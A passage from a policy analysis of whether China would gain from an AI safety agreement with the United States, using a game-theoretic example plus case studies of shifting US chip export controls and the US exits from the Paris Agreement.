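Agreements with many members have another protection, because the remaining members can carry on if one leaves. Von Borzyskowski examined withdrawals from 532 international organisations since 1909 and found that they generally do not end the organisation, though losing a founding member can make it end sooner. Withdrawal by an economically powerful country even seemed to help organisations survive, often because they reformed or the country came back. Heinkelmann-Wild (2021) finds in *After Exit* that some institutions decay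 after American exits while others prove resilient. An agreement between only the United States and China has no other members to keep it going.

### Waiting for the election

China could also wait to decide until it knows who will succeed Trump. Suppose that the November 2028 election revealed for certain whether the new president would keep the agreement, and that China could get the same terms in January 2029.

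By waiting two years, China would give up gains worth $1.85b$. It would avoid incurring $C$ if the next president was going to cancel the agreement, and would incur it two years later if the agreement was going to last. Together these savings are worth $C(1-0.9025q)$. With $C = 5b$ and no extra loss $L$, they exceed $1.85b$ when $q$ is below about 0.70. Signing at once is profitable when $q$ is above 0.55, so between 0.55 and 0.70 China would gain from signing at once but gain more by waiting.

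The risk of an extra loss makes waiting more attractive. With $L = 10b$, China should sign at once only if $q$ is above about 0.90. If $q$ is 0.8, signing in 2027 would leave it about $1.0b$ worse off, while waiting would bring an expected gain of about $0.3b$. A Chinese government that followed this advice would look uninterested in AI safety to Washington, even though it was only waiting for information.

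An election will reveal much less than this example assumes. Trump had campaigned on renegotiating the Iran deal and still took almost sixteen months to leave it. The terms may also change. If Wu is right that Trump is unusually willing to bargain, China could wait two years and then get no offer from the next president. And if AI is about to become much more dangerous, the first two years might be worth far more than $1.85b$.

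Beijing can learn from the election result only if the candidates would treat the agreement differently. Americans have split sharply by party over some treaty withdrawals. In a survey on the Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly unarmed surveillance planes over one another's territory, an average of 74.5% of Democrats opposed leaving and 67.7% of Republicans supported it, according to Fletcher Forum's *Polarization, the Open Skies Treaty, and the Future of U.S. Treaty Commitments*. Beijing would have good reason to wait for the result if an AI agreement divided Americans like that. Otherwise, it could infer little about the agreement's future from which party won.

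### Do other countries blame the leader or the country?

A broken promise might also damage later deals. How much depends partly on whether Beijing blames past reversals on Trump or on the United States.

In McGillivray and Smith's model of punishment aimed at leaders, a foreign government refuses to cooperate with a leader who has cheated but resumes cooperation with the successor. They give the example of Jordan, whose Arab neighbours cut economic ties after King Hussein declined to enforce sanctions on Iraq around the time of the 1991 Gulf War. When he died in 1999, the neighbours quickly offered help to his son, although the son had changed few policies.

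This kind of punishment gives voters a reason to remove a leader who cheats, since that restores cooperation, and it gives a leader who wants to stay in office a reason not to cheat. In the model, if holding office is worth 10 points a year to a leader and mutual cooperation is worth 3, the leader will keep a deal even if next year's gains count for only one-eleventh as much as this year's. Without the threat to the leader's job, those gains would have to count for half as much.

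However, the advantage exists only if voters can easily remove both leaders, and Chinese citizens cannot easily remove Xi. The threat of removal would have little effect on Trump either, because he must leave office in January 2029 whatever he does. It could matter more to a successor who hoped for a second term, but only if voters cared enough about an AI agreement to punish the president for losing it.

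*The Impact of Leadership Turnover on Trading Relations Between States* (McGillivray and Smith 2004), a later paper by the same two scholars, examines how trade between pairs of countries changes when a leader does. In democracies, trade stayed fairly constant whether or not the leader changed. In autocracies, a change of leader typically reduced trade, though it helped restore trade where relations had been poor. This counts against the view that elections make democracies unreliable partners. But companies carry out most trade, and many of them keep buying and selling whoever is president, while a government's promise to share warnings about AI has no comparable business activity to sustain it.

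Renshon, Dafoe and Huth, in *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics* (2018), examined the question of blame directly in two survey experiments with Americans recruited online. In the first, 1,804 people read about a territorial dispute between "Country A" and "Country B". The researchers randomly varied whether Country A had stood firm or backed down in earlier crises, whether it had the same leader during those crises, and how much control that leader had over foreign policy. Participants then estimated how likely Country A was to stand firm this time.

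People put the chance that Country A would stand firm at 80% on average if it had stood firm before and 35% if it had backed down. When the leader had complete control of foreign policy, slightly more than half of the effect of past behaviour survived a change of leader. The country's record moved estimates by 51 points if the same leader was still in charge and by 28 points if a new one had taken over.

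Reputation was also tied more closely to leaders who had more control. Keeping the same leader strengthened the effect of past behaviour by 24 points when the leader had complete control and by 16 points when the leader had very little. In the second experiment, which used a detailed scenario about a confrontation between the United States and Iran, the increases were 11 and 5 points.

If Da is right that Trump dominates his administration, Beijing should therefore blame Trump for much, but not all, of what happens before 2029. This inference is loose because Renshon and colleagues measured a reputation for standing firm, which is different from a reputation for keeping promises. They also surveyed ordinary Americans, who may reason differently from Chinese officials who have spent their careers studying the United States.

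### What withdrawal has cost other countries

*Damaged Relations* (Schmidt 2023) examines actual broken commitments in treaties with three or more members. Between 1945 and 2010, countries ratified such treaties 74,255 times and unilaterally withdrew only 572 times. Schmidt focused on the 222 cases in which a country was the first to leave a treaty, because one exit often prompts others.

For each exit, Schmidt compared the remaining members with similar countries outside the treaty, counting how often each group later ratified other treaties that the departing country had already joined. Over the seven years after an exit, the members ratified 7.9% fewer of these treaties, relative to the outsiders. For a typical treaty with 25 members, that means about 339 ratifications instead of 368. Outsiders did not change their behaviour, even though the exits were public. Schmidt concludes that a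 country reacts much more to promises broken to it than to what it hears about promises broken to others.

By that reasoning, the American exits from the Iran deal and the Paris climate agreement should matter to Beijing more than most exits, because China belonged to both. The effect was also stronger when a major power left. Exits from economic and security treaties did more damage to cooperation on other subjects than exits from environmental and human rights treaties did.

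Schmidt found that countries that left agreements lost about as much cooperation whether or not they replaced their leader in the following years. This suggests that other countries blame the state rather than its leader, contrary to the Jordanian example. France was an exception. After Charles de Gaulle withdrew it in 1966 from the NATO agreement on allied forces stationed in one another's countries, other members joined fewer treaties with France. By 1972, after he had left office and died, they were joining as many as before.

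Schmidt's finding is the best available evidence on the question, but it fits an AI agreement imperfectly. The study excludes bilateral treaties because the records usually do not show which side ended them. It ends before Trump's withdrawals and includes only nine first exits from security treaties. Joining a treaty that the United States already belongs to also requires much less trust than giving it secrets about a Chinese AI model. Even so, a fall of about 8% is a modest penalty, and governments usually go on making agreements with a country that has left one.

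The United States also sometimes rejoins agreements it has left. Arias argues in *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow* that global agreements often survive an American exit, and that the country can rejoin when its politics change. In the worked example, cancellation is permanent, and the agreement is worth $4.5b$. Suppose instead that every new term had an even chance of bringing a president who honoured the agreement, whatever the last one had done, and that China could resume it without paying $C$ again. The agreement would then be worth about $10.4b$, so it would be worth signing at a cost of $5b$ unless each American exit also caused a large loss $L$.

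### The number nobody has

The probability $q$ represents what Chinese leaders believe about future presidents, and no Chinese official or scholar is known to have put a figure on it. Counting past reversals would not supply one, because the result depends on which kinds of promise are counted. The Lima statement and Biden's AI order, for example, had different outcomes after the same change of president. Xi and his advisers may disagree about the question, or may never have thought of it as a probability.

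Using a single $q$ also ignores differences between inaugurations. If one new president has already kept an agreement, officials and companies may depend on it by the time the next takes office, so the agreement could become more likely to survive as it ages.

The example also includes only reversals that happen when a new president takes office. But Washington has tightened its chip rules partway through a president's term, and China broke off climate talks in 2022. If no new president ever cancelled the agreement, but it had a 5% chance of ending each year for some other reason, such as a crisis over Taiwan, its value would fall from $19.0b$ to about $9.3b$, almost the same as with a $q$ of 0.8. Beijing could then have good reason to put little into an agreement even if it weren't worried about elections.

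Finally, what China contributes could itself change $q$. If Beijing expects a reversal and contributes very little, the next president will lose very little by leaving. If it shares findings that American agencies come to rely on, Washington will lose more by leaving, and the agreement is more likely to last. But those contributions would also hurt China most if the next president left anyway.

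## Chips: what Beijing did when US export policy kept changing

Since 2022 Washington has granted and withdrawn access to AI chips often enough to show how Beijing treats a benefit another government can take away. Chinese companies have three times lost access to the best chip that Nvidia, the leading American maker, could legally sell them. Biden imposed the first two restrictions well into his term, and Trump imposed the third within three months of returning to office.

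### The rules since October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China chips that combined high computing power with fast links to other chips. The rule covered Nvidia's A100 and H100, the best chips then available for training large AI models. Nvidia slowed the links and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. On 17 October 2023 the department dropped link speed from its test, so the A800 and H800 needed licences too. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had far less computing power but plenty of fast memory, so it was better at running finished models than at training new ones. In December 2024 Biden's officials also restricted that kind of memory and put about 140 more companies on the Entity List.

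Biden's last chip rule, issued in January 2025, let 18 close partners buy advanced chips freely, limited most other countries to about 50,000 each through 2027, and continued to bar China from buying them. Trump's Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. China still could not buy the chips, but its companies found it easier to rent them in countries that Biden had planned to limit.

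By then Trump had blocked the H20 by requiring a licence to sell it to China. His officials told Nvidia of the requirement on 9 April 2025, and the company took a $4.5 billion charge for stock it could no longer sell. *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) ("Nvidia stops selling H200 chips to China; third-quarter results beat expectations"), from the Chinese business news outlet Caixin, describes the requirement as an important bargaining chip in the tariff fight. In July the administration told Nvidia it would grant the licences. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from those sales, but later that month it told investors that no regulation required the payment.

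The rule on subsidiaries of Entity List companies lasted an even shorter time. The Commerce Department published it on 30 September 2025 and suspended it on 10 November.

Trump made his largest concession on 8 December 2025, when he said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, which has roughly six times the computing power of the H20. The licensing rule followed in January. Chinese buyers could buy at most half as many chips as Nvidia sold in the United States, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns*, and the US government would take up to 25% of the revenue. The chips are made in Taiwan and shipped to China through the United States, which charges a 25% tariff when they enter. This tariff probably gets around the Constitution's ban on taxing exports.

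The latest change took effect on 19 November 2026, when Trump brought back part of Biden's worldwide system, which he had dropped eighteen months earlier. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, sellers now need a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. They also need one for most sales of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

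| US measure | What happened to it | Same president? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls of October 2022, extended in 2023 and 2024 | Trump made an exception for the H200 | No | In force |
| Worldwide rule, January 2025 | Commerce declined to enforce it from May 2025 | No | Replaced by a narrower rule |
| H20 block, April 2025 | Lifted in July 2025 | Yes | Nvidia is not shipping |
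| Subsidiaries rule, September 2025 | Suspended in November 2025 | Yes | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| H200 permission, January 2026 | No formal change | – | Open on paper, but Nvidia is not shipping |
| Limits on rented computing power, November 2026 | Closed a gap open since May 2025 | Yes | In force |

### How much of this came from elections

Trump overturned Biden's policy three times. He dropped the worldwide rule, blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 to China that Biden had allowed, and allowed sales of the H200 that Biden's rules had barred. Two of those changes helped China, so the change of president brought it more relief than harm. Trump also reversed his own policy three times, on the H20, the subsidiaries rule and the rented chips, so about half the reversals had nothing to do with a change of president.

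Chinese companies lost access to a chip in October 2022, October 2023 and April 2025, or about once every seventeen months up to now. If elections were the main danger, a company could count on its supply for most of a four-year term. Three events are too few to give a reliable rate, but they suggest that the risk is closer to a yearly one, and that the worked example in the last section fits chips badly because it assumes a single moment of danger at each inauguration.

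Elections still matter because they decide who reverses the policy. Biden changed his chip policy often but always tightened it, so a Chinese buyer could at least guess the direction of the next change. Trump both tightened and loosened it within months.

His reasons had little to do with voters. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters report, says the H200 permission followed months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, also seems to have had a large part in it. He pushed staff to approve H200 exports, sometimes over other agencies' objections, according to a report by the technology news outlet The Information, relayed in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026).

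Huang resigned in November amid allegations that included an affair with an alleged Chinese spy. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the limits on rented chips, announced days later, as the first policy response to that scandal. The official explanation, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is that renting chips abroad let companies get around existing controls, which had long been true.

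An election may have played some part even here. The rule came twelve days after Democrats won the midterms, and Morrison Foerster mentions predictions of intense congressional oversight as part of the background. Congress had also been pressing before the midterms. Roll Call (2026) reported that in January 2026 a House committee voted 42–2 for a bill to require licences for certain chip exports, despite White House opposition.

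None of this makes an American promise look more reliable to Beijing. A guarantee that bound the next president would not have stopped Biden in 2023 or Trump in 2025 from changing their own export policies, so a Chinese planner would also want protection against the president already in office.

These rules differ from a commitment on AI safety in that Washington never promised China a supply of H20s or H200s in any published text. It gave American companies permission to sell the chips, then withdrew some of that permission. The reversals show how stable the policy was, but most of them broke no promise to Beijing.

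### Companies stocked up and the government held back

Chinese companies responded to the threat of new controls by stocking up early. In August 2023, two months before the A800 became unavailable, the *Financial Times* reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. In the first three months of 2025, according to *The Information*, Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion worth of H20s.

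After Washington reopened sales of the H20, the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying it. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the chip. Nvidia denied that it had any backdoors. In August, Bloomberg reported that officials had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. The *Financial Times* reported that in September the regulator told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China.

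Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia shipped no H20s to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended in July 2025, but that it could earn as much as $5 billion from the chip in the next one. The lack of shipments is little evidence of Beijing's effect on sales, because American licences were not available for most of that quarter. The next quarter is better evidence, because Nvidia had licences by then. It sold about $50 million worth of H20s, 1% of the $5 billion it had hoped for. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, blamed geopolitics and stronger competition within China.

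H200 sales to China followed a similar pattern at first. In late February 2026, more than two months after Trump's announcement, a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had sold none there, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Two days later, Nvidia said it had US permission to sell a small number. Ma (2026) reports in the state-run *China Daily* article *Nvidia secures license for H200 chip sale to China* that the company still left China out of its data-centre forecast because of "regulatory uncertainty", a phrase that could refer to either government.

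Beijing approved no purchases during Trump's May visit or just after it, according to Hass, although the visit was an obvious occasion to do so and Trump had taken criticism at home for allowing the sales. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Expects Zero Revenue From China* (2026) reports that the following week Nvidia was still unsure whether it would earn anything from the H200, and that Huang told CNBC the company had conceded the market to Huawei and other Chinese makers. In mid-July, Kessler still described exports so far as "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

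Beijing relented a little in August, when ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s under import licences that China granted case by case (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). The United States had reportedly licensed each company to buy up to 100,000, but most had to stay outside the mainland. The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026) puts the first shipments at less than 1% of Nvidia's $89 billion in quarterly data-centre revenue.

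Sales then grew to $2.4 billion in the quarter ending 25 October, but few chips seem to have reached mainland China. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. About 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing was withholding approval for large imports, according to two people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so Washington's permission was no longer the obstacle.

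The stockpile and the sales figure are hard to reconcile. If an H200 costs about $25,000, $2.4 billion pays for fewer than 100,000 of them. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the Hong Kong chips as sold, or 600,000 is too high. Even a much smaller stockpile would exceed the number of chips that had reached the companies.

On 17 November Kress, by then interim chief executive, said Nvidia had stopped shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason. Chinese import limits, the mood in Washington or Nvidia's own caution after the scandal could explain the halt, so it is poor evidence of what Beijing wants.

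Two days later the committee's Republican chairman, Brian Mast, published details of licence applications. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) puts the total requested for China at 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips, of which the Commerce Department had approved more than 879,000, about a quarter. Buyers may have asked for more than they expected to get, but they did want the chips, and both governments were limiting how many they could buy.

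### Money and orders for Chinese chips

Beijing has meanwhile spent heavily on building its own chip industry. Its main national chip fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion (about $47 billion) in 2024, each time under a different US president.

Beijing has also steered customers towards Chinese chipmakers. In November 2025 Reuters reported that the government had told data centres built with state money to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips already installed. The *Financial Times* reported the same month that some local governments were cutting electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that used domestic chips.

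These chips were scarce. In June 2025 Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, far fewer than the 3.4 million in the licence applications. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), which studies competition with China's Communist Party, cited a press report that the shortage had led Beijing to ration the output of SMIC, the country's leading chipmaker. Kessler and the committee had reason to stress China's weakness, since it made the controls look effective. But if they were even roughly right, turning away Nvidia's chips hurt Chinese AI companies a great deal.

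### Fear of being cut off again

On 3 December 2024, the day after Biden's last big round of controls on China, four Chinese industry associations told their members to be careful about buying American chips. They represented semiconductor makers, internet companies, carmakers and telecoms firms. The semiconductor association said American chips were "no longer safe, no longer reliable" because Washington kept changing the rules at will, and the carmakers' association complained that the changes had disrupted supply.

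That is the clearest Chinese statement of the argument. Such associations rarely act without official approval, and all four spoke on the same day, so the government very probably agreed. They were talking about American chips in general, but they objected specifically to the changing rules. They spoke seven weeks before Trump returned to office and did not mention the change of president.

Official Chinese complaints about the H20 and H200 have mostly concerned the chips themselves rather than changes in US export policy. The internet regulator cited security, and a social media account run by the state broadcaster called the H20 unsafe, outdated and bad for the environment. Caixin implies, in a remark about the tariff fight, that Washington used supply as a weapon, but it does not say that Beijing turned down chips for that reason. The explanation that China does not want to depend on American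 technology comes from Reuters reports carried by AsiaOne.

American officials gave Beijing good grounds for the fear. In July 2025 Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said on television that the aim was to sell Chinese developers enough to get them "addicted" to American technology. The *Financial Times* later reported that Chinese leaders found his remarks insulting and that this had hardened the guidance against the H20. The H200 licence terms also give American customers priority. Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026) reports that a seller must show that exports to China will not reduce manufacturing capacity for American customers. A shortage in the United States could therefore stop the supply without any policy reversal.

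But fear of a cut-off does not by itself explain why Beijing refused chips it was allowed to have. Chips already in Chinese data centres keep working after Washington bans further shipments, so a government worried only about future supply would have let the 600,000 H200s in at once, as the companies surely would have.

Beijing's refusal of Nvidia chips makes more sense given its effect on domestic chipmakers. Every order that goes to Nvidia is one that Huawei does not get, and it keeps Chinese programmers writing for Nvidia's software. If Beijing expects another US cut-off, it has a reason to make companies use worse Chinese chips now, so that better ones exist when the cut-off comes.

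### Protecting Chinese chipmakers

Beijing might want a domestic chip industry even if American supply were secure. It set up the national fund eight years before the first AI chip controls, and its 2015 industrial plan called for much greater self-sufficiency in chips. Advanced chips are valuable and have military uses, which gives most governments that can afford a domestic industry enough reason to try to build one.

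The condition that most of the licensed H200s stay outside the mainland is consistent with protecting Huawei's home market, since it would let ByteDance and Tencent train models on good chips abroad while Huawei kept its customers in China. Fear of a cut-off explains the condition poorly, because Washington can reach chips in a foreign data centre more easily than chips in China, and in November it targeted foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies.

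But protectionism alone doesn't explain the timing. Between 2014 and 2025, Beijing wanted its own chips but still let companies buy American ones freely. Huang has said that Nvidia once had 95% of China's market for advanced AI chips. By the summer of 2025, Washington had cut off supply three times, and Huawei had a chip that companies could use for some of the same work. The evidence isn't enough to separate the effects of these two changes, partly because the cut-offs gave Huawei its customers.

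### Security and bargaining

The security worry is plausible. In 2025 American lawmakers proposed requiring location verification in exported AI chips, and the Chinese regulator cited such proposals when it summoned Nvidia. If chips could also be switched off remotely, a later president could disable even those already delivered. The H200 rule also requires independent testing in the United States before the chips go to China, which a suspicious Chinese official might see as a chance to tamper with them. Nobody has published evidence of such tampering.

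Security concerns would justify keeping foreign chips out of government systems, and the order to state-funded data centres did roughly that. Those concerns explain less well why Beijing let ByteDance and Tencent have some H200s but not many, since both companies hold data on hundreds of millions of Chinese people.

Beijing has used its own exports to bargain. On 9 October 2025, nine days after Washington published the subsidiaries rule, China announced sweeping controls on rare earths, and its Commerce Ministry listed the rule among its grievances. Within five weeks both sides had suspended their measures. They have since extended the suspensions in step, even for the minor Chinese measures covered in Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

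Beijing may have refused the H200 to hold out for something better. The news site Domino Theory noted in May that Washington had not agreed to loosen controls on stronger chips such as the Blackwell-based B30A. Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls under Biden, thought China saw the American wish for AI talks as a chance to win concessions that would help it catch up.

The timing only modestly supports this. Beijing let in the first H200s about a month before Xi's visit to Washington, which may have been a goodwill gesture or may reflect how badly ByteDance and Tencent needed the chips. It was still blocking large imports in November, days before the Shenzhen meeting, and got tighter controls in return, so if this was a bargaining tactic, it has failed so far.

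The most likely account combines two of these motives. Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, and repeated American cut-offs made it willing to force that goal on companies that would rather have bought from Nvidia. Security concerns affected which buyers it restricted most, and diplomacy may have affected when it relaxed the restrictions. Hass connects Chinese caution with what happens after January 2029, but he is writing about the US-China relationship as a whole. No Chinese source is known to have given the next US presidential election as a reason for turning down chips.

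According to Domino Theory, Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, has proposed that Washington offer looser chip controls in return for an AI safety pact. Offering more H200s would probably gain Washington little while Beijing is refusing the ones it can already have. Offering Blackwell chips might gain more, but Congress is close to banning those exports until at least mid-2028.

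Beijing's behaviour over chips is also an uncertain guide to what it would do about AI safety. When the US became an unreliable supplier, Beijing could pay Huawei to make substitute chips. But it has no domestic substitute for an American warning that an American model has escaped control, so doubts about Washington would give it less reason to reject such a warning than to replace American chips.

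## Climate: what China did when the United States left the Paris Agreement

China has twice had to decide whether to carry on with the Paris Agreement after the United States withdrew. Under this 2015 accord, nearly every country sets a target for its own greenhouse gas emissions. Unlike a ban on chip sales, which directly deprives Chinese companies of chips, leaving a climate agreement withdraws only the US share of a joint effort. China would face a similar decision if a later US president dropped an AI agreement.

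### In, out, in and out again

Barack Obama and Xi did much to bring about the Paris Agreement. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Report on US Damage to Global Environmental Governance* (2020) credits three joint US-China statements, issued between 2014 and 2016, with laying the groundwork. The two presidents submitted their countries' acceptances together on 3 September 2016, just before a G20 summit in Hangzhou. The agreement came into force on 4 November, four days before Trump won his first election.

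Trump announced on 1 June 2017 that the United States would leave, but members could not give notice during the agreement's first three years, and withdrawal takes effect a year after notice. His government gave notice on the first possible day, so the United States left on 4 November 2020, the day after the election he lost to Biden. Biden accepted the agreement again on his first day in office, and the United States rejoined on 19 February 2021, 107 days after leaving. That day, in *The United States Officially Rejoins the Paris Agreement*, the new Secretary of State placed climate change "at the center of our domestic and foreign policy priorities" (Blinken, 2021).

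The slow exit did little to hold Washington to its promises. When Trump announced the withdrawal in 2017, he also stopped work towards the American emissions target and ended payments to the Green Climate Fund, which helps poorer countries. Obama had promised the fund $3 billion and paid $1 billion.

Trump ordered a second withdrawal on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. The three-year ban on giving notice of withdrawal had restarted when Biden rejoined, but expired in February 2024. The United Nations' official notification, *United States of America* (2025), lists the US notice as given on 27 January 2025 and the withdrawal as taking effect on 27 January 2026.

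In January 2026 Trump announced that the United States would also leave the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the 1992 treaty under which the Paris Agreement was adopted. No other country has announced that it would leave. The United States formally began withdrawing on 27 February, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). The withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027, and the United States remains a member until then.

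### Why leaving was easy

Obama never sent the Paris Agreement to the Senate, where he had little chance of finding 67 votes. Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* (2026) quotes the law professor Michael Gerrard, who says Obama reasoned that the agreement placed no binding legal obligations on the United States and so did not need the Senate's approval. Other countries had accepted a weaker text partly to avoid the need for a Senate vote. In a roundtable on a possible American exit, published by the environmental news site Dialogue Earth, one participant attributed the agreement's lack of legal force to the difficulty of getting a treaty through Congress. The participant added that if the United States left anyway, its domestic disputes would once more be "playing out overseas".

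President Obama joined the Paris Agreement by executive action, so President Trump could leave it without congressional approval. No statute required the United States to meet its emissions target, and most of the policies for meeting it were agency rules that Trump could begin to repeal.

A Senate vote might not have kept the United States in the Paris Agreement, even if Obama had held out for one. The Senate approved the UNFCCC by 92 votes to 0, according to Carbon Brief, and Trump is leaving it by the same method he used for Paris, a letter and a year's notice. US membership of the convention did last longer, since Trump left it alone throughout his first term. That may be because of the Senate's vote, or because the convention requires so little of its members that there was nothing to gain by quitting.

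The difference in legal form may matter more for rejoining. Biden needed only a signature and 30 days to rejoin the Paris Agreement. But only members of the UNFCCC can belong to Paris, so a president who wanted to return in 2029 would have to rejoin the convention first. Sue Biniaz, an American lawyer who helped design the Paris Agreement, finds persuasive the argument that the Senate's 1992 approval still holds, so no new vote is needed. Joanna Depledge of Cambridge University thinks a vote is needed and sees "no way back now". No court has ruled on the question.

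Democrats are already promising to try to rejoin the Paris Agreement. At the UN climate conference in Turkey this November, which Trump's government did not attend, visiting American politicians said the United States would return "with humility" (Volcovici, 2026, *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31*).

### China's pledges beside the American dates

If American exits lowered Chinese effort, China's promises should have weakened, or at least stalled, after 2017 and again after January 2025.

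| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | Pledges to cut emissions to 26–28% below 2005 levels by 2025 | Pledges that its carbon dioxide emissions will peak around 2030 |
| June 2017 | Announces that it will leave Paris | Says it will keep to the agreement |
| September 2020 | Six weeks from leaving | Promises a peak before 2030 and carbon neutrality before 2060 |
| September 2021 | Back in since February | Promises to build no new coal power plants abroad |
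| January 2025 | Orders another exit | Says its resolve "will remain unchanged" |
| September 2025 | Four months from leaving | Promises emissions 7–10% below their peak by 2035 |
| November 2026 | Misses the annual UN talks for the second year running | Restates its targets |

China made its most ambitious climate pledge, carbon neutrality (adding no more carbon dioxide to the air than it removes), while the United States was leaving the Paris Agreement for the first time. It first pledged an absolute cut in emissions during the second US withdrawal. Xi announced the pledge one day after Trump told the UN General Assembly that climate change was a "con job".

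The 2020 pledge is weaker evidence than it looks. Biden was ahead in the polls when Xi made it and had promised to rejoin, so Beijing may have expected the Americans back within months and wanted to act before they could press for more. That explanation does not fit the 2035 target, which China announced when Trump had more than three years left in office. But every member of the Paris Agreement was due to submit a new target in 2025, and China could hardly have skipped it while presenting itself as reliable.

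The EU's climate commissioner, Wopke Hoekstra, called China's 2035 target "clearly disappointing". Obama's negotiators had bargained with China over its pledge in 2014, but nobody in Washington was trying to in 2025. An American government that cared about the target might have got a larger one. The dates rule out a collapse in Chinese ambition, but they do not show what China would have promised if the United States had stayed in the agreement.

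Emissions are harder to interpret than pledges. The Chinese ministry complained in its 2020 report that American emissions at the end of 2018 were only 10.2% below their 2005 level, when the United States had promised a 17% cut by 2020. The United States then beat that target in 2020, the year it left the agreement, because of the pandemic, not because of any effort to cut emissions.

China's own figures need the same caution. Its carbon dioxide emissions have been flat or falling since March 2024, ten months before Trump's second exit order, according to *China’s quarterly CO2 falls 3% in largest drop since Covid* (Myllyvirta, 2026). But they rose by 2% early this year, when the grid wasted more wind and solar power (Myllyvirta, 2026, *China’s CO2 climbs 2% in early 2026*), then fell by 3.1% in the third quarter. The oil crisis around the Strait of Hormuz and a slump in construction caused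 part of that fall.

Investment in clean energy is better evidence. In the third quarter, solar, wind and nuclear output grew more than twice as much as total electricity demand, and in September electric vehicles made up 67% of passenger car sales. Yet China is also adding coal power capacity at close to record rates. Approvals for new coal plants surged in 2022, when the United States was in the Paris Agreement, so American exits are a poor explanation for the growth in coal power.

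### What Chinese officials and scholars said about American reliability

Chinese officials have been much blunter about American reliability on climate than on AI. In April 2021, two months after the United States rejoined the Paris Agreement, an American official told reporters that China was not doing enough. Foreign ministry spokesman Zhao Lijian replied that Washington "chose to come and go as it likes" and compared its return to a truant getting back to class. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Zhao Lijian's Regular Press Conference on April 16, 2021* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2021) also records Zhao asking how the Americans would make up for "the lost four years". His public remarks come close to the view that American promises end with the president who made them.

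China still dealt with Washington. Biden's climate envoy, John Kerry, was in Shanghai the day Xi renewed the 2060 pledge, and the two countries issued a joint statement that weekend. But Xi did not meet Kerry. He renewed the pledge to the leaders of France and Germany, as Bloomberg's *China Criticizes U.S. on Climate as Xi Meets Merkel, Macron* (2021) reports.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs took a calmer line in January 2025. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on January 21, 2025* (2025) records Guo as "concerned" about the new exit. His remark in the same briefing that people would question America's credibility was about Cuba, which Biden had taken off the US list of state sponsors of terrorism and Trump had put back six days later.

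Since then Beijing has mostly played down how much the Americans matter. Huang Runqiu, the environment minister, said in June that the UN process would not stop "or even slow down" without individual countries, according to AsiaOne's *Climate fight will not stall because certain countries drop out, China says* (2026). The November conference ended without an overall agreement. The American absence may have played some part, since Biniaz credits US negotiators with brokering many past deals. But the EU, the Pacific islands and many poorer countries also had their own objections. Li Gao, the head of China's delegation, expressed deep disappointment and said China would keep pursuing its targets, according to Global Times' *Chinese environmental official expresses 'deep disappointment' as COP31 ends without major deal* (2026).

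Chinese climate scholars took the American exit seriously but rarely saw it as a reason for China to do less. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *U.S. withdrawal from the Paris Agreement*, thought it would damage other countries' confidence in climate cooperation, but still advised China to aim for the upper end of its existing targets. Zhou Dadi, a member of China's national panel of climate experts, told Americans in San Francisco that "China would not change our policy", because the policy rested on science (WRI's *China Reaffirms Paris Commitments Ahead of Global Climate Action Summit*). Hao (2018), in *U.S. Withdrawal Affects More Than the Sino-U.S. Relationship*, expected cooperation between the two governments to suffer and China to turn to the EU, as it had when George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol, an earlier climate treaty.

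### What became of the 2021 and 2023 statements

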